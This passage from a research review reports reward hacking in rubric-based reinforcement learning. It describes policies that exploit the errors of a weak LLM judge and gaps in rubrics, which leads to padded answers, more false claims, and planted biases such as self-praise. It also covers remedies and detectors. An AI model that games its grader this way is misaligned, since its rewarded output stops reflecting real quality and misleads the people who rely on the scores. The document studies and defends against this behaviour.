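The scores are clearer evidence. In medicine, the score from GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, kept rising, while the score from the outside judges rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. The training reward did not reveal the problem, as in the R-Align experiment where a policy collapsed under a judge with good benchmark scores.

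*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reported the same rise and fall in 2022 for policies trained against scalar reward models. A larger model supplied the "true" score. Under the paper's assumptions, independent noise in the reward would only have slowed the gains, so something else must explain the fall, such as systematic errors that a policy can exploit.

Results on HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria and GPT-4.1 as the grader, support this account. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the medical policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the score reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Both policies finished well above the starting model, so part of the improvement also appeared under a different rubric and grader.

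The problem also occurred in larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their exploitation rate in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. The examples in the table are invented and refer to the bicarbonate question.

| Error by the training judge | Share (%) | Example of a response that gets credit |
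|---|---|---|
| Accepts one part of a requirement with several parts | 32.9 | Shows the calculation but not the lower dose |
| Accepts the right topic without the required claim | 21.1 | Discusses dosing but never recommends 150 mEq |
| Infers a claim that the response does not make | 17.9 | Says "initial dose" but not that it is partial |
| Overlooks a missing reason or qualification | 16.6 | Recommends a partial dose without saying why |
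| Accepts a related idea in place of the required one | 8.3 | Warns about sodium instead of rapid correction |
| Accepts too few items | 3.1 | Names two risks where the criterion requires three |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but each kind of error made up nearly the same share of the total for both judges, and these shares hardly changed during training. A stronger judge therefore makes fewer of these errors but does not eliminate any one kind.

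### Qualities that the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse response if the rubric omits something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three outside judges compare the starting model with the medical policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

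The judges also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric. The last column gives the change when the same policy answered HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
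| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The overall rating fell in all four runs. In medicine it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. In science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. Even in the best case, science with GPT-OSS-120B, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons without a rubric.

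A likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while less than 9% rewards it for being free of errors or unwanted content. It is much easier for a rubric writer to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble.

During training, the share of criteria satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. These are correlations, and the team did not test the explanation by training a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

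*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a RubricHub rubric with some criteria that are easy to satisfy. The rubric is for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. A response earns points for using the exact phrase "ligament laxity", for using each of two medical names for the condition at least twice, and for including a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit". A response can meet all these criteria without telling a parent anything more about the usual age.

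### How far to trust the outside judges

The preference for the starting model depends partly on the judges' instructions, which score factual correctness by the number of errors. A response with one or two errors gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3. If 10% of claims were wrong, a response with 20 claims would get a 5 and one with 40 would get a 3. The instructions also tell the judges to prefer a short, accurate response to a longer one with several mistakes.

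Responses that met more of the criteria rewarding inclusion tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria they met (−0.01). The policy may have made more errors mainly because it wrote more. Extra false claims can still harm a patient, but the lower rating does not show that the policy knew less medicine.

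The result was also weaker on HealthBench. Among prompts where both kinds of judging produced a winner, judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy on 43% of those from HealthBench and 18% of those from RubricHub.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per domain. The outside judges scored 79 to 81 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect. These scores are within the range other studies report for agreement between human experts. The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 80, and the weak one, GPT-4o-mini, about 75. By this test, the outside judges are better than GPT-4o-mini but no better than GPT-OSS-120B, so it is unclear which is right when they disagree with GPT-OSS-120B.

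The three outside judges are also less independent than they seem, even though they come from different developers. Each agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, while agreement with experts was more modest. These two measures are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that the judges share some errors.

The expert comparison used responses from older GPT-4 models, not from policies trained against a judge, and it covered individual criteria rather than overall preferences. The evidence that GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit is therefore stronger than the evidence that the trained policies became worse overall. Physicians could settle the second point by comparing the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

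### Changing the criteria at every step

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut throughout training, so Yang and colleagues leave out a new random subset of each rubric's criteria at every step. They score all 16 responses to a prompt on the same criteria so that GRPO can compare the scores.

The method should make it harder to gain reward by exploiting a single criterion. Suppose two responses are each four points ahead of their group, one from a single four-point criterion and the other from four one-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average two points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first response and 1 for the second. The noisier signal should slow the learning of tricks that exploit only one criterion. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

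They trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, to grade the policies' responses to prompts from other datasets. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies. The last column gives the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged to be met but Claude did not.

| Domain | Criteria left out | Best score (%) | Average score, steps 400 to 600 (%) | Disputed credit (%) |
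|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. If each run were stopped at its best point, dropout would add at most 0.3 points in medicine and 2.3 in science. Even with half the criteria left out, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Leaving out 60% of the criteria in medicine lowered the late average to 27.7%, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

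The medical gains are also within the variation between runs. The team ran one dropout setting twice, in medicine with a 4-billion-parameter policy. The late average was 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are larger, but each comes from a single run.

Dropout works less well when criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups similar criteria and removes them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the reported comparisons. One setting was repeated with another pair of runs, in which ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2% to 25.1%.

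### Checking criteria with code

Another remedy is to rely less on the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use fixed code to check the criteria for each prompt that concern a definite value, and a judge to grade the rest. A language model first extracts the value from the response, and the code then compares it with the correct value. The language model never sees the correct value, so it cannot copy it.

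The Huawei team tested the method on questions about images, charts and documents. Policies trained with it on three datasets averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 across 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for RLVR and 73.5 for the starting model. The comparison with RLVR shows that the additional criteria helped, but not how much the code checks contributed.

An audit with deliberately faulty responses better isolates the effect of the code checks. Adding the checks reduced the rate at which the scorer wrongly gave credit from 15.1% to 11.5% for responses with no final answer, and from 21.2% to 18.0% for responses designed to fool it. Accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% with or without the checks, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the difference. A policy could still exploit the remaining errors.

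Yu and colleagues also set the reward to zero if a response clearly fails an essential criterion, so that minor points cannot make up for a serious failure. In the bicarbonate example, both answers would get zero, the detailed one because it recommends the full dose and the short one because it fails the calculation criterion, which the rubric also marks as essential. Comparing them would therefore give GRPO no training signal. Code could check for the 150 mEq, but a judge would still have to assess the explanation.

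Neither measure helps with qualities that the rubric omits. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds an overall rating that does not depend on the rubric. If code can check none of the criteria and the two scores have equal weight, a response that scores 0.8 on the rubric and 0.4 overall receives a reward of 0.6, while one that scores 0.6 and 0.8 receives 0.7. With the rubric alone, the first response would have received the higher reward.

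Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with this reward raised its average score on five tests of instruction following, writing and general requests from 51.4 to 60.1. However, the team reduced the weight of the overall rating as training went on, which weakens this safeguard late in a run, when reward hacking tends to be worst.

### Detecting hacking during training

Developers could also stop training when a policy starts to exploit its judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write responses $o$, and measure how likely the same policy would be to write them without the rubric $C$. The average difference per token,

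$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)\big],$$

moves toward zero as the policy learns to write as if it had seen the rubric. Within each run, its correlation with the outside judges' rubric scores was 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of them. But it cannot reveal what a rubric leaves out. Under GPT-OSS-120B it kept improving to the end of training, although the judges without a rubric preferred the starting model.

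Testing a detector of reward hacking requires knowing when the hacking began. To make the onset known, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a bias in the reward. One judge grades the response by its rubric, and a second adds 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a certain format. Hacking begins when the combined reward diverges from the rubric score and the feature becomes common among high-scoring responses.

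The team trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on health and instruction-following prompts, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. It began as early as step 68 for blessings in health answers and as late as step 478 for self-praise in instruction following. Hacking began sooner for features that already tended to occur in good responses early in training. On HealthBench, the policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, while the one that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, below the starting model's 42.8.

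Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University then built an agent that searches the training logs to find when hacking starts. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, responses and combined scores, but not to the planted bias. Its best version found hacking in all six runs. Four of its estimates of the start fell within the reference range, and the other two were five and six steps early. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the runs.

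One of those reference ranges was 142 steps wide, which made it easy to hit. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison does not measure false alarms. Each run had only one planted bias, whereas an ordinary judge may have many overlapping biases. The agent reports when hacking began and what evidence it found, but it does not repair the reward.
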